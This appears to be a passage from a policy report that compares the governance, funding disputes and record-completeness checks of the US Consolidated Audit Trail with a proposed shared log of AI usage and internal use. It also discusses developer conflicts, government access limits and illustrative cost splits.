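The brokers' main complaint is that the organisations that regulate them also decide what they pay. The Operating Committee can set the CAT's funding, including brokers' fees, according to a FINRA notice in the Federal Register (2026). The SROs can also discipline a broker that reports late or inaccurately. Some large brokers run private trading venues that compete with the exchanges for orders, so an exchange could gain from a rule that made reporting more expensive for those brokers.

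The SROs can reply that they had good reason to keep the CAT's costs down because they funded it themselves for years. According to CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?*, they paid for all of its creation and upkeep from 2012 until a funding model took effect, and the SEC approved the first such model only in September 2023. But the SROs expected to recover part of the money from brokers later, which weakens this reply. The SEC has to approve the fees, though, which limits what the exchanges can charge.

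A better argument against giving brokers control is that regulators use the CAT to catch brokers who break the rules, and a broker with a vote could help decide how much the regulators see. The SEC raised this problem when it asked for comments on strengthening the Advisory Committee.

FINRA also has a conflict of interest, because it owns a share of the CAT and its subsidiary, FINRA CAT, has the contract to run it. FINRA should want a cheap contract and a strict review of the contractor's work as an owner, but it has reasons to want neither as the contractor's parent company. It abstained when the SROs hired FINRA CAT in 2019, and the plan provides for members with a conflict to stay out of a vote.

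The exchange groups can outvote FINRA, which also limits the damage. FINRA itself complains about this, so it seems unlikely to be running the committee for its subsidiary's benefit. Its influence more likely comes from expertise. FINRA CAT's engineers know the system best, so the committee depends on them to estimate how much a change would cost and how long it would take. The exchanges could replace FINRA CAT, as they replaced Thesys, but they have seen how disruptive that is.

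The SEC has the opposite problem from the brokers, because it can require features without paying for them. For example, it required the CAT to link public price data to order records, then later exempted the SROs from doing so. It also dropped the requirement to collect customers' names and addresses after the SROs had spent years on it. The SEC might have been more selective if the money had come from its own budget. In April, it asked whether a different funding model would make it weigh costs and benefits more carefully.

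The SROs can fairly answer some of the criticism about cost by pointing out that they had to build what the SEC demanded. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade group for brokers, puts more of the blame on the SROs. Its *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* criticises "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". Both explanations are plausible. The SEC could ask for too much because others were paying, and the SROs could spend too freely because they expected brokers to share the bill.

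### The SEC's plan to take control

*SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that the SEC's review of the CAT came after both SIFMA and FINRA called for changes to the CAT's funding and oversight. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed replacing Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, under which the SROs and brokers would each report to the SEC or its designee (*Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail*). The public can comment until January 25, 2027, under File No. S7-2026-40.

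According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the SEC says disputes over cost and priorities are hard to resolve because each exchange has one vote and the SEC has none. The SROs paid for the CAT but never fully controlled what it did.

The proposal would remove two of the conflicts. Exchanges would no longer set fees for brokers, and the SEC would have to pay for any feature it wanted from its own budget. FINRA's conflict would shrink even if the SEC kept FINRA CAT as the contractor, because FINRA would no longer be one of the owners supervising the work.

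However, the SEC would become more powerful. It already writes the reporting rules and investigates the companies that report. It would also own the database and could decide how much access the SROs get. Congress could restrain the SEC through its budget, but that is a clumsy way to settle whether an exchange may run a particular search.

Brokers' groups support the proposal, including SIFMA (2026) and the American Securities Association, whose president called the CAT a "honeypot" of investors' data that exposed Americans to government surveillance without a warrant, as Randall reports. Handing the database to the government need not conflict with that worry, because the SEC could already search the CAT under the SROs' ownership and had removed customers' names by the time of the proposal.

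In response to the SEC's April questions, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX all supported having Congress fund the CAT. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, also recommended this. Most of these supporters would stop paying directly for the CAT if the SEC's plan were adopted, so their support is weaker evidence than it first appears that the SEC would govern it well. They might have supported almost any new owner with its own funding.

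Nasdaq and Cboe also want all SROs to have equal access to the data, which they now have as owners. If the SEC took over and FINRA's subsidiary kept running the system, the exchanges could get slower or narrower access than FINRA. They would still need the records to meet their legal duty to police their own markets.

In August, SEC chairman Atkins expected the transition to continue until late 2027, according to FTF News. The SROs therefore have to keep running a system they may soon lose, which gives them little reason to start lengthy improvements.

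### How the conflicts would carry over to AI

Each conflict at the CAT has a likely equivalent in a shared AI log.

| At the CAT | In a shared AI log |
|---|---|
| Exchanges help set the costs of brokers they police and sometimes compete with | Large developers choose a log format that smaller rivals must pay to adopt |
| FINRA is an owner, and its subsidiary has the contract | A developer's cloud business hosts the log |
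| The SEC requires features that the SROs pay for | A regulator demands years of full conversations at the developers' expense |

A consortium would also have to deal with voting blocs. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum's six members ran a shared log with one vote each, so a majority was four. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If the three voted together, they could block any decision and would need only one more company to pass one. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, might vote with OpenAI, but even with Meta's support they would be one vote short of a majority.

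These ties are looser than those between Nasdaq's six exchanges, which have a single parent. Google competes with Anthropic as well as investing in it, and might welcome scrutiny of it. But if a consortium copied the stock-price plan and gave each corporate group one vote, companies linked only by a minority investment would still vote separately. The consortium would have to set how large a stake makes two companies count as one.

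AI developers' customers would be in a weaker position than the brokers. In the mortgage example, the log would contain conversations with the bank's customers, and the bank would probably pay for the system through higher prices, but it might not even have an advisory seat.

### When the developer is the operator

Leaving the logs with each developer avoids conflicts between owners, since each log has only one owner. But it also makes the log depend on how the company treats its staff, as a dispute at OpenAI illustrates.

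On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

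Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company is entitled to stop employees from sharing certain secrets, and "sensitive information" could mean anything from a safety concern to a customer's data. OpenAI holds most of the emails and policies that might settle the matter.

The case is relevant to logs largely regardless of whose account is correct. An engineer who notices that a developer's internal-use log has stopped recording some of its agents would have to describe confidential systems to report the gap. The developer decides what is confidential and who may discuss it with an evaluator. After seeing three colleagues fired, a cautious engineer might say nothing, even if the company had good reasons for firing them and would have welcomed the report.

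California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Those recipients do not include a private evaluator such as METR, and a gap in a log might not look like a catastrophic danger to the person who finds it. If a regulator left the logs with developers, it could require them to let staff report missing records to the regulator and the outside auditor without asking a manager first.

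### When the government is a customer

An independent body run by the government would have no commercial reason to hide a developer's mistakes. But it could have other reasons to misuse the log, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows fairly clearly what they might be.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

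In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and its ruling still stood in mid-November.

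The two rulings concern different designations, so both can stand for now. A developer therefore cannot be sure whether disagreeing with a government customer is protected speech or evidence of a security risk.

If a federal agency had held Anthropic's logs during this dispute, the internal-use log would have given it a record of employees testing and changing Claude. Government lawyers trying to prove that the company could influence its models would have wanted those entries, even though they were collected for another purpose. Other developers would have noticed, and a company negotiating with the Pentagon might then record as little as the rules allowed.

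The usage log creates a conflict in the other direction. It could show what government staff asked a model to do, including whether they used it for the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out. Officials would have a strong reason to exempt their own use, and could often cite secrecy to justify it. An exemption would leave the overseer with the least information about one of the most powerful users.

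The CAT offers little guidance on this problem because the SEC investigates traders but doesn't trade shares for itself, so the database doesn't record any orders of its own. The CAT does offer a useful precedent for limiting what a government may do with a log, since Rule 613 gives the SEC and the SROs access for regulation and oversight under the securities laws. A similar limit for AI could let an agency search the logs for safety violations but forbid it to pass them to officials who buy AI services or are suing the developer. This limit would work better if the operator had to refuse improper requests and courts had to exclude evidence obtained in breach of it.

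For classified use, the operator could keep a separate log that only cleared inspectors may open. The inspectors would need to report to someone other than the agency using the model, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

### Safeguards

Of the CAT's problems, vote allocation is the easiest to fix on paper. A consortium can give each corporate group one vote before it has any members who might object. This prevents a company from gaining votes by creating subsidiaries, but it doesn't address interests that all the members share, such as keeping internal-use logs private.

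Outside directors could help with the problem of shared interests if they have enough votes and information. The Advisory Committee has some information but no votes, and Citadel's complaint suggests that this can achieve little. A director with a vote could be nearly as weak if the members' staff prepared every paper the board read. Outside directors would need the right to inspect the log themselves and a small staff who don't work for a developer. It would also help to require their consent for decisions such as shortening how long the operator keeps records or choosing a contractor that a member owns.

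If the developers choose the operator's directors, they can pick people who rarely object, while directors chosen by a president may side with the administration against a company it dislikes. Splitting the appointments between a regulator, the developers and groups representing users would make it harder for any one of them to control the board.

Fixed terms protect a director who has made an unpopular decision. A consortium could appoint outside directors for, say, five years and allow their removal only for misconduct. A developer operating its own log could similarly protect the person in charge of it by requiring the board's independent members to approve a dismissal.

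A fixed term is less dependable in the US government. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the job protection that Congress had given members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, because it made them too hard for the president to remove. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms had ended. The director of the government's AI testing center, who was fired within days of being hired in 2026, had no comparable term. A non-profit that chose some of its own directors might be better protected, although a government that funded it could still cut that funding.

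Published minutes would let outsiders see who had weakened a log. At the CAT, the SEC has required any SRO that did not approve a quarterly progress report to explain why in public. In April it asked whether the Operating Committee should reveal more about its discussions and whether this would create security risks. An AI operator could publish each member's votes, every change to the log's format, and the number of searches each agency made and the number the operator refused. It could withhold descriptions of its defences and the names of people under investigation. If a consortium voted to delete conversations after 30 days instead of six months, a regulator would learn of it before the records were gone.

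Separating the operator from the users of the log would address some of the worst conflicts of interest. The SEC has worked this way for decades. Its staff get brokers' records from the electronic blue sheets through a system that FINRA owns and licenses to them, and they had to request data from OATS and COATS, so another organisation had some record of what the SEC requested. The drawback is that the operator may learn whom the SEC suspects. With AI logs, that would be a serious problem if the suspected developer ran the log, but much less serious if the operator had no connection to the developer.

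For AI, a contractor or non-profit could hold the logs while a public agency searched them. The adjudicator that Chan and colleagues propose could decide whether to approve requests that would identify users. The operator would keep a tamper-evident log of every search, and an inspector who works for neither organisation would hold copies. An official who wanted to look up a political opponent's conversations would then need the adjudicator's approval, and could not erase the record of the attempt without help from both the operator and the inspector.

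## What the system costs and who pays

When the SEC approved the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2016, it expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The SROs' first budget for 2025 came to more than $248 million. They have since cut spending, but their 2026 budget of about $156 million is still nearly three times the original estimate. A brokers' group and the trading firm Citadel Securities have gone to court twice over who should pay.

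### Why the forecast was wrong

The 2016 plan assumed that the CAT would load about 58 billion records each trading day, or 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, the CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024.

| | 2016 forecast | First 2025 budget, with 2024's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | $248 million |
| Records or events a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion |
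| Cost per million | $3.82 | $1.61 |

Each record therefore cost less than half as much to handle as forecast. At $3.82 per million, 154 trillion events would have cost about $588 million. The forecast failed because more than ten times as much data arrived as planners expected.

This comparison is rough because the plan's "records" and the later "events" may be different units. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) gives a separate average of 384 billion messages a day for 2024, or about 97 trillion over 252 trading days. At that volume, the cost is $2.56 per million messages, still well below the forecast.

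Much of the growth came from options. An options market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell options. A single company's shares can have hundreds of options, with different prices and expiry dates, and when the share price moves, the market maker's software revises its quotes on all of them. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. In early 2024, options quotes made up 63% of CAT events.

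Citadel told the SEC that volume can't fully explain the overrun, since the budget fell in 2025 while trading was at record levels. That is a fair point, because the bill depends on both the number of records and the work the operator does on each, and the SROs lowered it by reducing that work.

Brokers' own systems for producing reports have always cost more than the central database. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the industry would spend $1.7 billion a year on the CAT, mostly on those systems. Some of that would have replaced spending on older systems. SIFMA's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2025) argues that the true figure is much higher.

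### What the savings removed

The SROs reduced the 2025 budget to about $228 million in May of that year and $188 million in November. They needed the SEC's permission for most of the changes, which came in three rounds:

- In December 2024 the SEC relaxed the requirements for processing, searching and storing options market makers' quotes. It also let the plan processor move raw data and working copies to cheaper storage after 15 days.
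- In September 2025 it allowed more time to link the steps of an order, and relaxed the rules on reprocessing late records, on the online search tool and on how long the CAT keeps data.
- In early 2026 it wrote several of these exemptions into the plan, ended the collection of customer information and approved a cap on spending.

The cuts also reduced the service regulators receive. An investigator may wait longer for an order's full history or have a less capable search tool. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026) maintains that the cuts have not impaired the CAT's core surveillance functions, but it cites the SEC's own orders and does not compare investigations before and after the cuts.

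Some of the savings also shifted costs to brokers, who now have to supply customers' names on request, usually through the electronic blue sheets. The SEC made 5,109 blue-sheet requests in 2024, up from 3,722 in 2014, and expects the number to rise. The CAT's budget does not include the brokers' costs of answering them.

CAT LLC, the SROs' joint company, puts the year's total at $147.0 million in its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026), revised at the end of March. The budget's notes account for only $4.2 million of savings against the original estimate, so this total and the $156 million may not cover exactly the same items. Cloud hosting is the largest item, at $77.5 million. The system for customer and account information still costs $21.3 million, in equal quarterly charges. The SROs no longer have to collect names and addresses, but the system still has to produce the customer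 codes.

### The fight over the brokers' share

The 2016 plan required SROs and brokers to share the cost but didn't set each group's percentage. Exchanges and other trading venues would pay according to their share of trading, and brokers according to how many messages they sent. The SROs proposed, withdrew and resubmitted several versions of a fee schedule. Meanwhile, they lent their joint company the money to build and run the CAT, hoping brokers would eventually repay much of it.

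In September 2023 the SEC approved the SROs' fifth proposal by a split vote. The proposal charged a fee on each completed trade, based on the number of shares, with an option contract usually counting as 100 shares. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange each paid a third. FINRA paid the final third when a trade took place off an exchange. For past costs, the SROs would cover their third by cancelling part of what the company owed them. They also agreed to absorb about $83 million linked to the late start and the failed contract with Thesys, and the 2020 penalties for missed deadlines could further reduce the amount they recovered.

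The fees on individual trades were tiny. In one illustration of the charge for past costs, each broker would have paid about 1.4 cents on a trade of 1,000 shares. But the formula did not count quotes, so a market maker that sent a million quotes and completed one trade would pay only for the trade. The fee gave it no reason to reduce the traffic that was driving up the cost. The SEC considers trading volume a reasonable proxy for the burden each firm creates, but charging by message, as the 2016 plan intended, would have matched that burden more closely.

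The brokers objected more strongly to letting the SROs charge their own third back to their members, which FINRA began doing. The SEC calculated that brokers would bear 77% of the cost if only FINRA passed on its full share, and 100% if every exchange did the same.

On July 25, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the 2023 model. Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, writing for the court, found three faults with the SEC's decision:

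- The SEC had always said that SROs and brokers would share the cost, and it gave no good reason for now allowing brokers to pay everything.
- It had ignored the effect on incentives. The SROs set the budget, and they would have little reason to keep it down if they could hand on the whole bill.
- It had relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though the costs had since multiplied.

The SEC replied that it could reject any unfair fee an exchange proposed. This did not reassure the court, because these fees take effect as soon as an exchange files them, and brokers can't ask a court to review the SEC's decision to let one stand. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce had made a similar complaint when she voted against the model, writing that "nobody with financial skin in the game" would set or review the budget.

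The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful, and it did not object to equal thirds. Brasher wrote for the court that building the CAT had cost eight times the SEC's estimate, comparing $518 million spent by the end of 2022 with a top estimate of $65 million. But the $518 million included running costs, while the estimate covered only construction. The SEC has since put construction at $58.6 million in 2016 dollars, which is within its estimate but excludes $72.8 million that the SROs spent on Thesys's system and then wrote off. Including that brings the total to about $131 million, or twice the top estimate.

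### The 2026 model

CAT LLC stopped sending invoices in November 2025 and began covering its expenses from its reserve. On March 16, 2026, the SEC approved a new model that again divides the cost into thirds. Unlike the old model, it bars SROs from creating new fees to pass their share directly to brokers, and it bars anyone from billing brokers for the CAT after March 31, 2028. The SEC set the expiry date because it was still reviewing the whole system.

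SIFMA had already pointed out that an exchange could get around the ban by raising an existing fee instead of adding a new one. The SEC accepts that this could happen. It says it would review any such increase, and that brokers are equally free to recover their own share from customers. The ban therefore determines who is billed but not who ultimately bears the cost.

Citadel and the American Securities Association sued over the new model on March 24, according to the association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*. They object to the indirect route and argue that the SEC can't lawfully fund the CAT outside Congress's budget process. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) and the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported them. The dispute was still unresolved in June,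 according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. CAT LLC budgeted $8.9 million for legal costs in 2026, almost as much as the US government gives its AI testing center in a year.

The table shows how much each third would be if fees covered the whole $156 million and were split equally, and the funding sources in the revised budget.

| Source | If fees covered $156 million | Revised 2026 budget of $147.0 million |
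|---|---|---|
| SROs | $52 million | $5.05 million |
| Buyers' brokers | $52 million | $5.05 million |
| Sellers' brokers | $52 million | $5.05 million |
| Reserve | None | $131.9 million |

CAT LLC built up the reserve from fees charged under the model that the court threw out. Citadel asked the SEC in January to restrict use of the reserve. The SEC declined to write an immediate rule and later concluded that the SROs were allowed to spend the money. CAT LLC expects the reserve to fall from $155.4 million to $23.5 million by the end of 2026, enough for about two months at current spending. It has warned the SEC not to assume that any SRO will lend it more.

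### Paying through Congress

SIFMA and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation want the SEC to pay for the CAT from its congressional appropriation. Randall reports that the SEC's November 2026 proposal includes this too. Taxpayers wouldn't necessarily pay more, because the SEC recovers its appropriation through fees on trades, which it charges the SROs under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act. The SROs collect these fees from brokers, who usually collect them from customers, so investors would probably still bear most of the cost.

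The main change would be that SEC officials would have to defend the budget. If they wanted a faster search tool, they would have to give up something else or persuade Congress to pay for it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation adds that a statute would authorize the fee, which should make it harder to challenge in court.

Congress might also cut the SEC's budget for reasons unrelated to the CAT, forcing the SEC to choose between the database and, say, its investigators. Exchanges and brokers could lobby for a smaller budget because the CAT was helping to catch their violations. Section 31 fees can also be erratic. SIFMA notes that the SEC's process for adjusting them depends on Congress passing a regular appropriation, which doesn't always happen on time, and the Committee wants the SEC to reduce the swings.

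An appropriation does not guarantee thrift either. Because the fees recover what Congress spends, another $10 million for the CAT would add little or nothing to taxes, so members of Congress have less reason to resist it than they would for most programmes. In April the SEC asked the public what could prevent cost overruns if Congress paid. The CAT's own budget suggests that costs can be controlled without changing the payer. Public pressure, a court defeat and looser requirements were evidently enough to make the SROs cut $92 million between the first 2025 budget and the 2026 one, while they still controlled the spending.

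### What would make an AI log expensive

No shared log of AI use exists on this scale, so the CAT's costs are only a guide. Cloud hosting made up between 66% and 75% of its running costs from 2021 to 2025. For an AI log, computing costs would depend mainly on whether the operator keeps full text, how long it stores the records and how quickly people need to search them.

Suppose that frontier developers together answer five billion requests a day. The metadata for each takes up 200 bytes, and the full text takes up 8,000 bytes, or roughly 1,300 words. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, the annual bill for a single copy, once the store is full, would be:

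| What the operator keeps | For six months | For five years |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | $44,000 | $440,000 |
| Full text | $1.7 million | $17.5 million |

These numbers are invented, and a real system would need backups and strong security. But a six-month retention rule would probably be cheap for companies of this size, even if they had to store the full text.

Reading the text would cost far more than storing it. The five billion requests would contain about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If a small model could read a million tokens for ten cents, reading everything would cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Reading one request in a hundred would cost under $4 million a year. An operator would therefore have to read a sample, or use metadata to decide what to read. It could also ask developers for the results of the filters they already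 run, although it would then inherit the filters' mistakes.

Agents could make the log much larger. At each step of a task, an agent's software often sends the model everything that has happened so far. If each of 100 steps adds one page, the model receives 5,050 pages in total, but only 100 of them are new. An operator that saved every request in full would pay to store the same pages again and again, so the log's format should let developers send only what has changed.

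Fast searches cost more because they need indexes and more expensive storage. The operator could keep recent entries ready for immediate search and move older ones to slower storage, as the CAT does. An analyst trying to stop the hospital extortionist needs an answer in minutes, but a researcher studying bias in five years of hiring decisions can wait until the next day.

Developers would also have costs. Citadel complained that constant changes to the CAT's reporting format had forced brokers to keep rewriting their software. Frontier developers are few and already generate usage logs, so their costs should be much smaller than the brokers' $1.7 billion. The operator could still help keep them down by changing the format only on dates announced well in advance.

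### Splitting a $60 million bill

Suppose a shared log costs $60 million a year, and six hypothetical developers have to split the bill. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million per engineer, 20 engineers would cost $20 million, leaving $40 million for computing, security and other expenses. Among the six, Alder and Birch run large consumer services, while Elm has few customers and uses most of its chips for internal research. Fir is a newcomer.

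| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of computing power | Equal split | By revenue | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $45 billion | 30% | $10 million | $27 million | $18 million |
| Birch | $30 billion | 25% | $10 million | $18 million | $15 million |
| Cedar | $15 billion | 15% | $10 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Dogwood | $6 billion | 8% | $10 million | $3.6 million | $4.8 million |
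| Elm | $3 billion | 20% | $10 million | $1.8 million | $12 million |
| Fir | $1 billion | 2% | $10 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |

Fir would object most to an equal split, which would take 1% of its revenue but only 0.02% of Alder's. A large developer might favor an equal split because its smallest rival could barely afford the fee.

If the developers paid in proportion to revenue, Alder and Birch would cover three-quarters of the bill. They could reasonably complain that Elm pays 3% although its internal agents may need the most watching. The developers would also argue about what counts as revenue. A search company could earn billions from advertisements beside AI answers and might say that none of it is AI revenue.

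Elm would fight a charge based on computing power, which would raise its bill from $1.8 million to $12 million. It could argue that training a model uses a huge amount of computing power but produces few usage-log entries. The operator would also have to find out how many chips each company runs, which developers keep secret, and verify the figures through cloud bills or site visits.

The voting rule could decide how costs are split. Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir would each pay less if costs were split by revenue than if they were split equally. If each developer had one vote, these four could impose the revenue formula on Alder and Birch. If votes were proportional to payments, Alder and Birch would control the operator.

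It might be fairer to charge separately for the two kinds of log. If the usage log cost $45 million and the internal-use log cost $15 million, the developers could divide the first cost by revenue and the second by computing power. Alder would pay $24.75 million, Elm $4.35 million and Fir $0.75 million. Elm would pay more than twice as much as under the revenue formula, but the increase would come entirely from the internal-use log, which its own work makes necessary.

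Charging AI developers for each log entry would be a mistake, especially for internal use, because the developer writes the first record and would save money by leaving things out. Such fees do look even fairer, since developers would pay for what they use, and the SEC has asked whether CAT fees should work this way. The SEC also asked about charging firms for late reports, which cost extra to process. An operator of AI logs could safely do the same if the penalty for omitting an entry were much larger than the charge for sending it late.

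Developers could raise their prices to recover the fee under any formula, so the bank in the mortgage example might end up paying part of it. A ban on passing the fee on would be as hard to enforce as the SEC's. The amounts are also small relative to the developers' combined revenue of $100 billion. The brokers' lawsuits suggest that developers would fight more over who could raise the fee than over whether they could afford it. A legislature could avoid some of these disputes by setting the formula, a spending cap and the procedure for raising the cap in law.

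The legislature could instead pay for the log from general taxes, which would weaken the developers' claim to control it. But in the United States, $60 million is six times the current budget of the government's AI testing center, and an administration or Congress that disliked what was in the log could stop the money. A fee like Section 31's would combine the two methods. Congress would approve the budget each year and an agency would recover it from developers, though Congress could still refuse its approval. The law should therefore let the operator build up a reserve of about a year's costs, as the CAT had when it lost its funding model, so that a lawsuit or a late budget doesn't interrupt the logging.

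## Whether the records are complete and accurate

Even an operator with steady funding and a fair board will receive some entries that contain mistakes and never receive others. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which records US securities orders, catches many of these faults because two firms usually report each time an order changes hands, whereas a developer's log often has no second report to check it against.

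### How the CAT joins an order together

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The two brokers and the exchange each report their own steps.

| Who reports | What happened | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Received the order from the customer | A17 |
| Broker A | Sent the order to Broker B | A17, R501 |
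| Broker B | Received the order from Broker A | R501, B88 |
| Broker B | Sent the order to the exchange | B88, R902 |
| Exchange | Received the order from Broker B | R902, X3 |
| Exchange | Executed the order | X3 |

The plan processor starts with A17 and finds R501 beside it. It then finds R501 beside B88 in a report from Broker B, and follows the links in this way until it reaches the trade. The SROs' plan, which the SEC quotes, describes this as a "daisy chain approach". The processor then gives all six reports the same number, so an investigator can retrieve the whole history in one search.

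One wrong identifier splits an order's history in two. If Broker B reports R510 instead of R501, Broker A's order seems to have been sent but never received, and Broker B's order seems to have no origin. An investigator looking into the customer would see that he placed an order but not what happened to it. If he were spoofing, his cancellations would be recorded under an order that isn't linked to any customer.

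A wrong clock leaves the chain intact but can make events appear out of sequence. Brokers should keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*. Exchanges have to keep theirs within 100 microseconds. Suppose Broker A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast, Broker B's is 40 milliseconds slow, and an order takes 10 milliseconds to travel from A to B. Both brokers are within the limit, but their records show Broker B receiving the order 70 milliseconds before Broker A sent it.

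The processor can still match those two reports by their identifier. The problem is worse when an investigator wants to know whether a trader at Broker B bought shares before or after someone else's large order reached Broker A. No identifier connects those events, so the investigator must rely on the clocks alone.

### Errors, corrections and fines

By noon on the next trading day, the processor tells firms about the errors it has found. The firms have until 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the trade to send corrections. Under the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), regulators receive the corrected and linked records by 8 a.m. on the sixth day, one day later than before.

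The maximum error rate for a broker is 5%. CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Transaction Compliance Report Card Glossary* explains that the monthly rate is errors divided by records processed, and that each broker's report card also counts the days when the broker's rate exceeded 5%. A broker below the limit must still correct its errors.

Error rates were well below expectations when brokers began reporting in 2020, according to WatersTechnology's *As June Deadline Looms, Broker-Dealers Begin Reporting to the CAT*, but the processor had not yet started matching one firm's reports with another's. In October, days before firms' reports on share orders had to match, Gresham Technologies' *Demystifying the CAT* put the error rate at around 10–12%. Mismatched identifiers on routed orders, like R510 in the example, were the largest cause of broken links between firms. Gresham sells software to firms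 that report to the CAT, so it had a reason to stress the problem. The jump is still plausible, because firms had probably been making these mistakes from the start and nobody could see them until the processor compared both firms' reports.

By 2025 the SROs were reporting that firms sent only 0.82% of events late and that only 0.07% needed relinking. These figures measure lateness, so they can't be compared with the earlier error rate. Even 0.07% of the events in 2024 would be about 108 billion. The SROs asked to stop relinking late records, which would have saved up to $2 million a year more than a looser schedule the SEC had already allowed. The SEC refused because even a small share of unlinked records can distort an analysis if those records are important to it.

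Some mistakes go uncorrected for far longer than three days. In the first ten months of 2025, firms submitted 94.2% of their repairs and corrections more than 60 days after the trade. FINRA's fines indicate how large these mistakes can be.

| Firm | Year | Faulty records | Fine | Fine per million records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Securities | 2024 | 42.2 billion | $1 million | $24 |
| IMC Financial Markets | 2024 | 21.8 billion | $1.2 million | $55 |
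| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | 36.6 billion | $1.4 million | $38 |

*Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (ThinkAdvisor, 2024) reports that Citadel's faults ran from its first day of reporting in June 2020 until August 2024. *FINRA Fines Citadel Securities, IMC Over Audit Trail Reporting* (Price, 2024) reports IMC's fine. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports Goldman's fine and adds that Goldman had failed to reasonably supervise its reporting.

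The numbers are so large because one software fault causes the same error in every record it touches. Global Relay's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2024/39* (2024) reports that in 31.2 billion records, Citadel had failed to enter a zero for the number of shares left after it fully cancelled an order, which would mislead hardly anyone. Another 4.3 billion lacked the code for an "immediate or cancel" order, which trades at once or is cancelled automatically. Without the code, an innocent order could look like one that a spoofer had placed and quickly withdrawn.

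Matching works best on facts that both firms report, such as the identifier of a routed order, and much less well on how one firm handled an order internally. FINRA therefore expects firms to correct bad data even when the CAT has not flagged it, and to compare samples of their reports with their own order records. FINRA's *CAT* describes how, for trades away from the exchanges, FINRA also compares CAT records daily with the trade reports that brokers send to its other systems, which can reveal a missing trade or a different price or volume.

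Operators make mistakes too. According to CAT NMS Plan's *Report Card*, the CAT overstated its error statistic for account identifiers for three months in 2024 and had to republish the figures.

### Finding a second reporter for AI

Business customers are the closest equivalent to Broker B. In the mortgage example, the bank's software could number each request and keep its own log. Each month, the bank and the developer could each send the operator a list of request numbers, times and model versions. If the bank listed 1,204,000 requests and the developer 1,198,500, the operator could tell them which 5,500 were missing without reading any conversations. Where the EU AI Act's logging duties apply, the bank would have to keep such a log anyway.

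However, the bank knows which model version answered only because the developer told it. The two companies might also share an interest in losing the same records, for example if the assistant had been turning away applicants illegally. Two brokers can collude as well, but an order that trades on an exchange leaves a record with a third party.

People who use a chatbot directly rarely keep their own log. An auditor can partly make up for this by sending requests from secret test accounts and checking that they appear in the developer's log. If the developer failed to log 1% of requests at random, 300 test requests would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one gap. But if the developer had left out only one particular customer's traffic, the auditor's test requests could all appear in the log, no matter how many the auditor sent.

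Billing data is a useful check on a usage log because the developer wants to be paid for every request, while customers would object to paying for requests they never sent. Developers charge many businesses by the token, so the tokens in the log should match those on the invoices. A developer that left requests out of the log would have to provide them free or leave a discrepancy. An auditor could also check the total against the company's revenue. This comparison would reveal missing volume but not whether the logged text was accurate. It also wouldn't work for free accounts or flat subscriptions, and if the same metering software produced both the log and the invoices, one fault could make both wrong.

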